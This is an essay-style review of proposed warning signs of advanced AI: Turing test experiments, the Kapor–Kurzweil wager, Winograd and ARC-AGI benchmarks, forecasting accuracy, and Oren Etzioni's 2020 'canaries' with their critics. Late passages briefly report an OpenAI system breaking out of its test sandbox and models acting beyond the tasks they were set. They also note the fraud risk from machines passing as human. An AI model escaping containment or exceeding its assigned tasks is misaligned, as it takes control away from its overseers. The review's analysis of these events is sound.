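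The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions and also had to answer someone else's. The sample of 36 judges is too small to rule out that judges can pick the human about twice as often as the machine. The result is useful evidence against the idea that models pass only in English with a researcher's script, but weaker evidence that they would pass a long interrogation.

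The transcripts of the American games suggest that better judges could identify the machines more often. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study. The original interrogators had been right 55% of the time, while the commercial detector GPTZero was right 89% of the time and the best language model 78%. The language models may have had an advantage because they were newer than the ones they were judging. Still, the transcripts contained traces of the machines that ordinary interrogators missed. Longer conversations did not reliably help, and the human judges stayed near chance at most lengths.

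### A wager with rules

In 2002, long before these experiments, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to charity. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out rules meant to settle in advance what would count as a pass.

Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The judges then rank the candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

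The rules also limit how they can be changed. The only permitted grounds are that a rule is inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or conflicts with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. That last ground is broad, but Kapor and Kurzweil must both agree to any change. If either is unavailable, a three-person committee decides.

The choice of judges is less secure. Kapor's argument relied on "a smart judge bent on exposing it", yet the committee can appoint anyone it thinks suitable. Three is also a small number. Suppose a machine had a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently. It would then fool at least two of them with probability

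3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely. Each session also has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how to combine their results.

The wager is still open. The final session is due in 2029, but a committee member can call one earlier. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how likely an AI was to pass under these rules, and they gave it an 85% chance.

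Kurzweil has so far rejected weak claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. He rejected Goostman's in 2014 and posted a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He also expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that language models had already convinced some people but that a valid test would have to last for hours. He could have claimed victory early by accepting a lower standard, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant the original one.

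Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) also explained in *Bet 1* what they thought the result would show. Kurzweil wrote that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. Kapor thought a machine would fail because much of what people know comes from having bodies and feelings, and nobody writes it down. He therefore expected a machine that learned from books to give itself away when a judge asked about human experience.

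Kapor's theory has done poorly in the short tests. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier experiment among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training. Kapor could still be right about judges who share a specialised experience and know how to ask about it.

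### Objections made before machines could pass

Two philosophers had argued long before that passing the Turing test would not prove intelligence. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man only matches symbols. Searle concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese either.

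In 1981, Ned Block objected that the test ignores how a machine produces its answers. The number of possible conversations of limited length is finite, so programmers could in principle store every sensible one. A machine that looked up each reply in this list could pass the test with about as much intelligence as a jukebox.

Block's example shows that good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but language models cannot be passing the test by looking up stored conversations, as his machine does. If each message could take only 1,000 sensible forms, an eight-message game could go 10²⁴ ways. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far too few to store them all. Anyone who accepts Block's argument therefore has to look at how the model works before deciding what its pass means.

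Searle's argument applies to every program, however well it performs, so no behaviour could count as a warning sign for someone who accepts it. The same is true of the complaint that Deep Blue searched blindly. A person who accepted Searle's argument in 1980 can repeat it now without changing their standard, but it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do. Segersven and Henttonen also think that people who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes.

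The psychologist Gary Marcus has been consistent too. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he responded to the 2025 result by calling the test a measure of human gullibility, and he quoted his 2014 article on Goostman, which made the same point. He also cited Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing was "not a sensible goal" for AI. He complained that the experiment lacked trained judges and hours of questioning, but this matters less to his position, since he said he wouldn't care if an AI passed a stricter test either.

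The experiments count against the gullibility explanation in its simple form. If the test measured only how easily people are fooled, ELIZA should have done about as well as GPT-4.5 with its persona, but it did far worse. Marcus pointed out that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA, 21% to 23%. That is effectively a tie, though still a poor result for a modern model.

Marcus had named a replacement for the Turing test in advance. His 2014 "comprehension challenge" would require a machine to follow an unfamiliar TV programme and answer questions about it, and he wrote that success would impress him. Nobody has fully built the challenge, which he estimated might cost $25 million to $50 million. Other researchers turned to cheaper substitutes such as Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

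### Did the test deserve to be dropped?

There is a good case that it did. *Learning to Play* (2026) objects that the test rewards deception and discourages a machine from showing abilities that people lack. In Turing's own sample dialogue, for example, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for 30 seconds, and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. In the recent experiments, too, interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. But this objection mostly shows that an intelligent machine could fail the test, which Turing had already granted, and it gives little reason to discount a machine that passed.

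A better reason is that interrogators paid little attention to intelligence. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games, but probed social and emotional qualities in half. After the paper appeared in May 2026, Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. This was not entirely a revision made after the fact, because he and Jones had written in 2023, when GPT-4 was still falling short of people, that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.

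The timing of other criticism looks worse. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reports that in June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, a DeepMind cofounder called the test outdated because of what ChatGPT could do. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that the traditional test could not reliably detect general intelligence. That had been clear since ELIZA fooled people, yet the old test remained the best-known public standard for another half-century. Scientific American says GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news" because standards had shifted, and suggests that the same systems would have caused panic in the 1990s.

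This is better evidence that public opinion moved the goalposts than that any particular critic did. Showing that a critic did so would require an earlier statement from them that a pass would be decisive, and Scientific American names nobody who made such a statement and then withdrew it. Kurzweil did make one, and he is still waiting for his stricter test. People who had assumed that fluent conversation required a humanlike mind are in the same position as Hofstadter was with chess, and should trust their next assumption of that kind less.

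They should also take the narrower result seriously. A pass shows directly that a machine can replace a person in a short conversation without the other person noticing, whatever it implies about intelligence. Jones and Bergen worry about fraud and manipulation for this reason. They found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made interrogators reliably better at spotting the machine.

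Turing's forecast about language has proved less accurate than his forecast about the game. Machines reached his 30% figure in 2014 and parity with human witnesses in 2025, but anyone who says that machines think can still expect to be contradicted.

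## Language and reasoning benchmarks

The result of a Turing test depends on who the judges are and how long they have. A benchmark avoids this by using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare a program's score with those of people or random guessing. It becomes a warning sign when someone names a score and says what reaching it would show. It is then fairly easy to check whether a program has reached that score. Most disputes about benchmarks are over whether the score reflects any wider ability, which is much harder to determine.

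### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in a 2012 paper. Its best-known question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

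The two sentences differ by one word, so a program that ignores that word gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. Always choosing the most recent noun, for example, scores 50%, the same as guessing. The test also excludes sentences that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so fast. The remaining questions seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as how objects fit into containers. People get about 95% of the questions right.

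The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions, taken largely from books, and the best got 58% right. If every question had two possible answers, the best of six programs guessing at random would score at least that high slightly more than half the time. But in May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the original schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1%. These models were trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar pronoun questions.

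In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Davis and Morgenstern assessed the result with three colleagues, though not Levesque. They recalled believing that a solution would make it possible to build machines that could do things considered unique to human intelligence. Several people had warned them against this belief. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had already stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, emailed Davis predicting that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without any understanding. Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. Other researchers suggested making programs explain their answers, but the authors saw no clear way to grade explanations.

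Kocijan and colleagues conceded that these critics "all turned out to be correct." They rejected their earlier assumptions that a program that solved the schemas would have common sense, and that it could then act intelligently. They had also assumed that machines must resolve pronouns the way people do. They still believed that common sense was a major unsolved problem, and doubted that any large set of short questions of one type could test for it.

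This was an honest revision, because they admitted the mistake and credited the people who had pointed it out. But they probably discounted the result too much. They wrote that solving the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" on the larger problem, which is close to saying that a system was as likely to solve it without common sense as with it. Their evidence supported a smaller discount. They cited experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues in which scores dropped significantly under stricter conditions, but acknowledged that the experiments covered only models specially trained on the task.

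They also named harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, so anyone who accepted those tests in 2022 should since have raised their estimate of machine common sense.

### ARC-AGI and François Chollet

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that most benchmarks measured the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets out his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows, how much practice it gets and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, a high score at chess or at resolving pronouns is little evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can raise skill with more training data.

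His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few input grids with their matching outputs, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

In a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a language model that scored 80% within a year would show that such models were on track to AGI. Chollet doubted that a model would score that high and said he would need to see how it had done so. If it had trained on millions of similar puzzles, he said, it would still be relying on memory. He would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to tasks unlike anything in its training data. He didn't say how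 many cases that would take, but before any model had achieved a high score, he gave his reason for discounting one.

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%. He accepted that o3 could handle new problems and did not dismiss the result as memorisation, although OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. In an analysis quoted in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he said that o3 generates and executes its own programs, in the form of written chains of reasoning.

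Chollet did not give up his view that making models bigger would not be enough. This was consistent with his statement in June that adaptation during the task was "the important part" and that ordinary language models lacked it. In March 2026 models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the original puzzles, which also supports him. But Patel had told him that believers in scaling expected to add the ability to adapt fairly easily, and Chollet had denied that it would be straightforward. OpenAI added it within six months. Chollet was right about what was missing but seems to have overestimated how hard it would be to add.

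In August 2025 Chollet said he had also cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models could now adapt in this way. He still thought something was missing, and in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* he argued that progress would come from systems that find their own solutions to new problems. Similarly, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models but said AGI still needed new ideas.

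### Did each new version come too late?

ARC Prize has released two further versions of the test and is preparing another. The dates are mostly evidence that it is not moving the goalposts, though it could look that way.

| Version | Launched | A result of 85% or more | What was public about the next version by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | In preparation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 91.25%, December 2026 | Already launched |
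| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | Questions it might address |

When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, it described ARC-AGI-2 as upcoming and said that o3 might score below 30% on it, a prediction that could have proved wrong. A preview of ARC-AGI-3 was available by August 2025, long before anyone had solved ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, states that the best contest entry in 2025 scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

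The methods also matter because of what Chollet had said about memorisation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard without internet access. Its agents wrote and tested a separate program for each puzzle, much as Chollet had said a solver would need to do.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and do so in few moves. The best AI score at launch was 0.51%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves.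 By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the reasoning-preserving software, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI. This was consistent with the organisers' statement at launch that solving the test would not prove AGI. They also admitted that they had been wrong to predict that machines would need more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. They still think a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which no model has fully done.

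The fourth version may be harder to defend. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was still exploring what the next generation should test. In December Faisal reported that the new version would target tasks that require new ideas and was planned for early 2027. But Chollet had written after the o3 result that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If the new tasks are also too hard for ordinary people, an AI's failure on them will not show that such tasks can still be created.

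The speed of these results is also evidence. The first version lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months.

### Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and later benchmarks

For some benchmarks, people published forecasts as well as opinions about what a high score would mean. MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MATH, released in 2021, has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each requiring an exact answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create both, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters.

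The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt thought even their longer-term forecast implied surprisingly fast progress, and wrote that he would be pretty impressed if a machine got more than half the problems right. Just before the June deadline, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close to the roughly 52% that the forecasters had expected in 2025. Steinhardt published the comparison and concluded that progress had been much faster than the forecasters expected. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made similar underestimates later that year.

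More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The table compares the median forecasts with the results. The last column divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything above 1 means progress was faster than predicted.

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
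|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, for 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| MMLU, for 2022 | 43.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), for 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use), for 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1), for 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), for 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
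| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), for 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

The error for MATH stands out, but the error for MMLU was about as large as the error for Cybench four years later. The reason the newer forecasts were better is also unclear. The respondents mostly came from the survey organisers' newsletter and social media followers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may have been better forecasters of AI, or progress may have become easier to extrapolate. Some also had more recent information, because the organisers added o3's results while the survey was open. Those results had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

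Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that two people can predict the same scores and disagree about what they mean. The benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's timeline, although they were useful evidence against the view that progress would stop. Respondents were less accurate about some practical consequences. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

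### When is it fair to discount a score?

A high score can mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers checked GPT-3 for this by searching its training data for test questions and comparing its scores on questions that did and didn't appear there. They found 132 Winograd schemas, but contamination explained little of the model's score, which was only 2.6% lower on the examples the search had not flagged.

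Outsiders who cannot search the training data can write new questions or keep a test set private, but a model can still learn the style of a private test. *ARC Prize 2025* warned of new forms of contamination, and the prize's organisers noticed a Gemini model using ARC's number code for colours, which nobody had given it.

A model may also get the right answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 original Winograd sentences. In one, a man sells his house, buys a new one and "will be moving out of it on Thursday." A program could work out that "it" is the old house without knowing anything about moving, because "moving out of his old house" is a far more common phrase than "moving out of his new house." A model that got those 37 sentences right and guessed the rest would score only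 about 57%, so these associations cannot explain a score of 90%.

A stricter check gives credit only when a model gets both sentences in a pair right. A program that ignores the changed word scores 50% on single sentences but zero on pairs. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues instead removed easy questions. They built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 crowd-written problems from which they filtered out those that a simple model could solve. Their best model scored 79%, compared with 94% for people, although a version of it had reached 90.1% on the original schemas. Shortcuts probably explain part of the difference between the model's two scores, but Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the WinoGrande questions flawed. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, closing most of the gap with people.

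Faulty questions make a benchmark less trustworthy, but they usually don't justify dismissing a high score. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contained errors, and Epoch AI puts the rate for SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses points, so a score in the low 90s may be as high as a capable model can get by answering correctly. If a model keeps matching the wrong answers, it has probably memorised the key. Experts can check for this by correcting a random sample of questions and scoring the models again.

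Low scores need similar scrutiny. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and traced much of the problem to software that discarded the model's earlier reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with more computing used on the games that were hardest for it. Developers can tune their software to public games, so this was weaker evidence than a test on hidden ones. But Astra's two scores on hidden games in September showed that the surrounding software could greatly affect results there too. Anyone who had named "AI solves ARC-AGI-3" as a warning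 sign would have needed to say which setup they meant.

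## Oren Etzioni's 2020 list of warning signs

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, listed four warning signs, none tied to a score, in an MIT Technology Review article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Etzioni thought fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown, but he was tired of trading speculation and wanted to name events that could settle the matter.

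### Four canaries and "ample time"

The four signs were:

1. a machine that formulates its own learning problems
2. self-driving cars that drive as well as people
3. AI doctors that come close to human doctors across a wide range of tasks and unexpected situations
4. limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni left out the full Turing test because he thought human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it, so the warning would come too late. He also left out games because he thought they showed too little. He credited AlphaGo's victory to the DeepMind engineers who had framed the problem and designed the solution. In October 2020, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he compared machine learning to baby penguins "fishing" when their parents catch the fish, chew it and feed it to them. He said that people choose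 the problem, the data and the measure of success, and the machine only finds the statistical patterns.

Etzioni's version of this argument is more useful than the similar complaints about Deep Blue and AlphaGo because, in his first sign, he specifies what a machine would have to do to deserve some of the credit.

The article concluded that none of the canaries was close to collapsing, so worrying about superintelligence distracted from problems such as unemployment and discrimination. Etzioni quoted Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said Ng was right until the canaries started dying. In the October conversation he added that their deaths would show that AI was "a lot closer than we thought". The promised response was therefore to change beliefs and then prepare. Once a canary collapsed, he wrote, there would be "ample time"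 to design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. He didn't say how long that was or why he expected it.

### The replies

The claim about time drew the most criticism. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Englander (2020) pointed out that Etzioni seemed to agree with much of his opponents' view, including that superintelligence could be very dangerous and might come soon after human-level AI. If the gap between the canaries and human-level AI turned out to be short, he too would have reason to worry earlier. A commenter added that Etzioni's conclusion could be no more certain than his claim about time, because anyone who sees a real chance that the time will be too short already sees a real risk.

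Another critic, who answered the article line by line, argued that an AI doctor would need so many human abilities that human-level AI would probably be close behind it. A sign that is harder to achieve is stronger evidence of progress, but it gives less warning. If designing reliable controls takes ten years and the sign comes five years before human-level AI, people who wait for the sign start five years late. The critic compared Etzioni's advice to withholding money from disease-control agencies until an outbreak had begun.

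Etzioni said that people who wanted to prepare anyway were repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to act as if God exists. Such arguments can support contradictory actions, since one can equally imagine a god who punishes Christians. This is a fair objection to arguments from tiny probabilities and infinite harm. But the critic replied that human-level AI arriving soon was more likely than a house fire, and that people insure their houses.

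Etzioni had already encountered the case for starting early. In 2016 he used a survey of AI researchers to argue that most of them did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that concern about the long-term risk did not depend on its being imminent.

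Englander made the best point in Etzioni's favour, which was that engineers would have to solve smaller versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could come into general use. Society would have some practice by the time human-level AI arrived, though Englander was unsure whether those solutions would work for more capable systems.

### The signs in late 2026

| Sign | Has it arrived? | What the answer depends on |
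|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | Partly | Whether the machine must also choose its own goal |
| Self-driving cars | Partly | Whether "human-level" refers to safety or to coping wherever people can drive |
| AI doctors | Partly | Whether a good consultation counts without the rest of the job |
| Limited Turing tests | Yes | Very little |

The language sign was the first to arrive. Etzioni cited Alexa's failure to answer a question based on the Winograd schema about the trophy as evidence that it was far off. Yet three months earlier, a model from his own institute had come close to human scores on the original schemas, though its builders doubted that this showed common sense. He also asked for a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which ChatGPT could hold by the end of 2022.

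In the Stanford conversation, Etzioni had also proposed a harder language test, a proper Turing test that would begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including its essay questions. He thought nobody would want to rely on GPT-3 to take it. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. Etzioni also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people, which a more capable machine might well not do.

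Etzioni's article called passing the Turing test a sign that human-level AI had already arrived, but the 2025 pass did not commit him to saying that it had. In October 2020, well before any machine matched people in the short version of the test, he had already agreed that the test as people usually ran it measured human gullibility, and said that a true one had to be careful, methodical and comprehensive.

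The first sign is harder to judge. AI agents can now do machine-learning research tasks about as well as experts, but in most tests people supply the problem and the scoring rule, which is the help Etzioni complained about. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), by Yutaro Yamada and colleagues at Sakana AI and several universities, describes a system that comes closer to meeting the sign. Given only a broad topic, the system proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the experiments, and wrote up the results. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one received scores high enough for acceptance.

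That paper tested whether adding a term to the loss function, the formula for error that a network learns to reduce, would help the network combine familiar parts in new ways. The added term didn't help much. But Etzioni had given "formulate the loss function" as an example of what a machine would have to do, and this system did it. The paper's significance is limited because workshops accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and because people chose which three papers to send.

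Etzioni's 2020 article also described a learner who wants to drive so she can be independent of her parents, and who plans her lessons accordingly. If the sign requires the machine to have its own motive, it has not clearly arrived. People also still direct much of the work at AI companies; Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. If the sign only requires the machine to work out what to learn and how after a person names a topic, it has arrived. It came sooner than some of Etzioni's opponents expected. The critic who answered him line by line had agreed that it probably wouldn't happen within ten years.

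Etzioni thought that limited self-driving cars should go on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but that the warning sign would arrive only when they reached human-level driving. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

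That is better than human-level driving if the measure is average safety. But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not have a fix yet. Etzioni had warned in 2020 about failures in "atypical situations", and a closed freeway is a fairly mild example. The service also covers only certain cities, so the cars still cannot replace a human driver everywhere.

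Legal restrictions are not always good evidence about a machine's ability, though. In 2020 Stanford's John Etchemendy worried that juries would punish a carmaker for a single mistake that an attentive driver would have avoided, even if the cars were far safer overall, and Etzioni shared the worry. Englander had noted that machines might become capable of a job before anyone could safely use them for it. A warning sign that depends on general use could therefore appear years after the ability it is meant to detect.

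The same problem affects AI doctors. Etzioni had said that reading medical scans was too narrow to count, and that a real AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested the interviewing in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Across 159 medical scenarios, actors playing patients had typed conversations with either Google's AMIE system or a primary care physician. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the physicians were not used to consulting by text, and neither they nor AMIE could physically examine the patients.

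In real clinics, the best-documented role for such systems has been assisting clinicians. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a study of 39,849 patient visits, published in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but they still made the final decisions. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once doctors have checked its first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Both systems do much more than read scans, but neither can take over a doctor's whole job.

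### What Etzioni has said since

In October 2020 Etzioni said the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He does not appear to have publicly revisited the list since. His other statements show how his views have changed, but not which signs he thinks have arrived.

In 2021 Etzioni appeared on a podcast that his Ai2 page, *Oren Etzioni*, lists as "The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI". By the end of 2023 he had conceded, in GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*, that the biggest surprise had been the arrival of general tools, because AI used to be narrow and developers had to start again for each application. His 2020 article had relied on that narrowness. In it he called AI systems "idiots savants" and said that the versatility of a five-year-old was decades away.

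Etzioni has not become an alarmist. In early 2026, he called AI agents "power tools, but still tools" in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, and said that reliable AI was still some way off. He also continued to focus on jobs, which he had ranked above existential risk in 2020. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first.

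Etzioni's position in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (October 2026) comes closest to the promised response. He and Tegmark disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's breakout from its sandbox, a closed test environment, was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. These points of agreement resemble the red lines that Etzioni had said there would be time to draw. It is hard to attribute his position to the warning signs, though, because he had already called for AI regulation in The New York Times in 2017.

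The language sign arrived about four years ago, so there is now some evidence about whether the time after a sign is "ample". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow down to leave more time for safeguards. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. This is one executive's forecast and may be wrong, but in July both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them. Etzioni could still be right if human-level AI is a long way off, but he expected people to use the time after a sign to build robust controls, and so far they have not finished building them.

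### Deriving the signs instead of choosing them

Etzioni chose his list by his own judgement and called it illustrative. A year later, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They first ask experts from several fields which milestones lie between current AI and some outcome of concern. The experts then help draw a causal map, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first would make the second easier to reach. The best warning signs are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, because reaching one suggests that a group of others may soon follow.

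Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with a map of the route to high-level machine intelligence, based on interviews with experts about the limits of deep learning. One candidate canary was flexible memory, the ability to store information and later retrieve, update and reuse it. Many other abilities on the map depended on it.

Such a map would have shown which of Etzioni's signs lead to many later advances and which lead to few. Conversation helps with medicine, research and almost any job that involves instructions, so it would have many outgoing arrows. The ability to formulate learning problems would also have many, because a machine that can decide what to learn can add to its own abilities. Driverless taxis and AI doctors need many earlier advances but lead to few later ones, so someone waiting for them would miss most of the warning. A map also lets critics challenge a single arrow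 without rejecting the whole list.

The map would not have supported the claim about ample time, because its arrows show which milestones depend on which, not how many years separate them. The map can also be wrong, as theories about chess were, if machines reach a late milestone by a route the experts left out. The milestones with the most arrows also tend to be the hardest to observe. Anyone can check whether a taxi has a driver, but researchers could argue for years about whether a language model's memory is flexible.

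## Public bets on AI milestones

Etzioni set no deadline for his warning signs, named nobody to judge them, and faced no penalty for leaving the list alone. A bet usually has a deadline, a judge and a penalty for being wrong, which is why Kapor and Kurzweil wrote such long rules for theirs. Of four other well-documented bets about AI, two are over, and both losers conceded. It is much harder to find out whether they changed the wider view that led them to bet. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that Michael Vassar, who took the other side, emailed to ask how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating".

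### Yudkowsky and Christiano on olympiad gold

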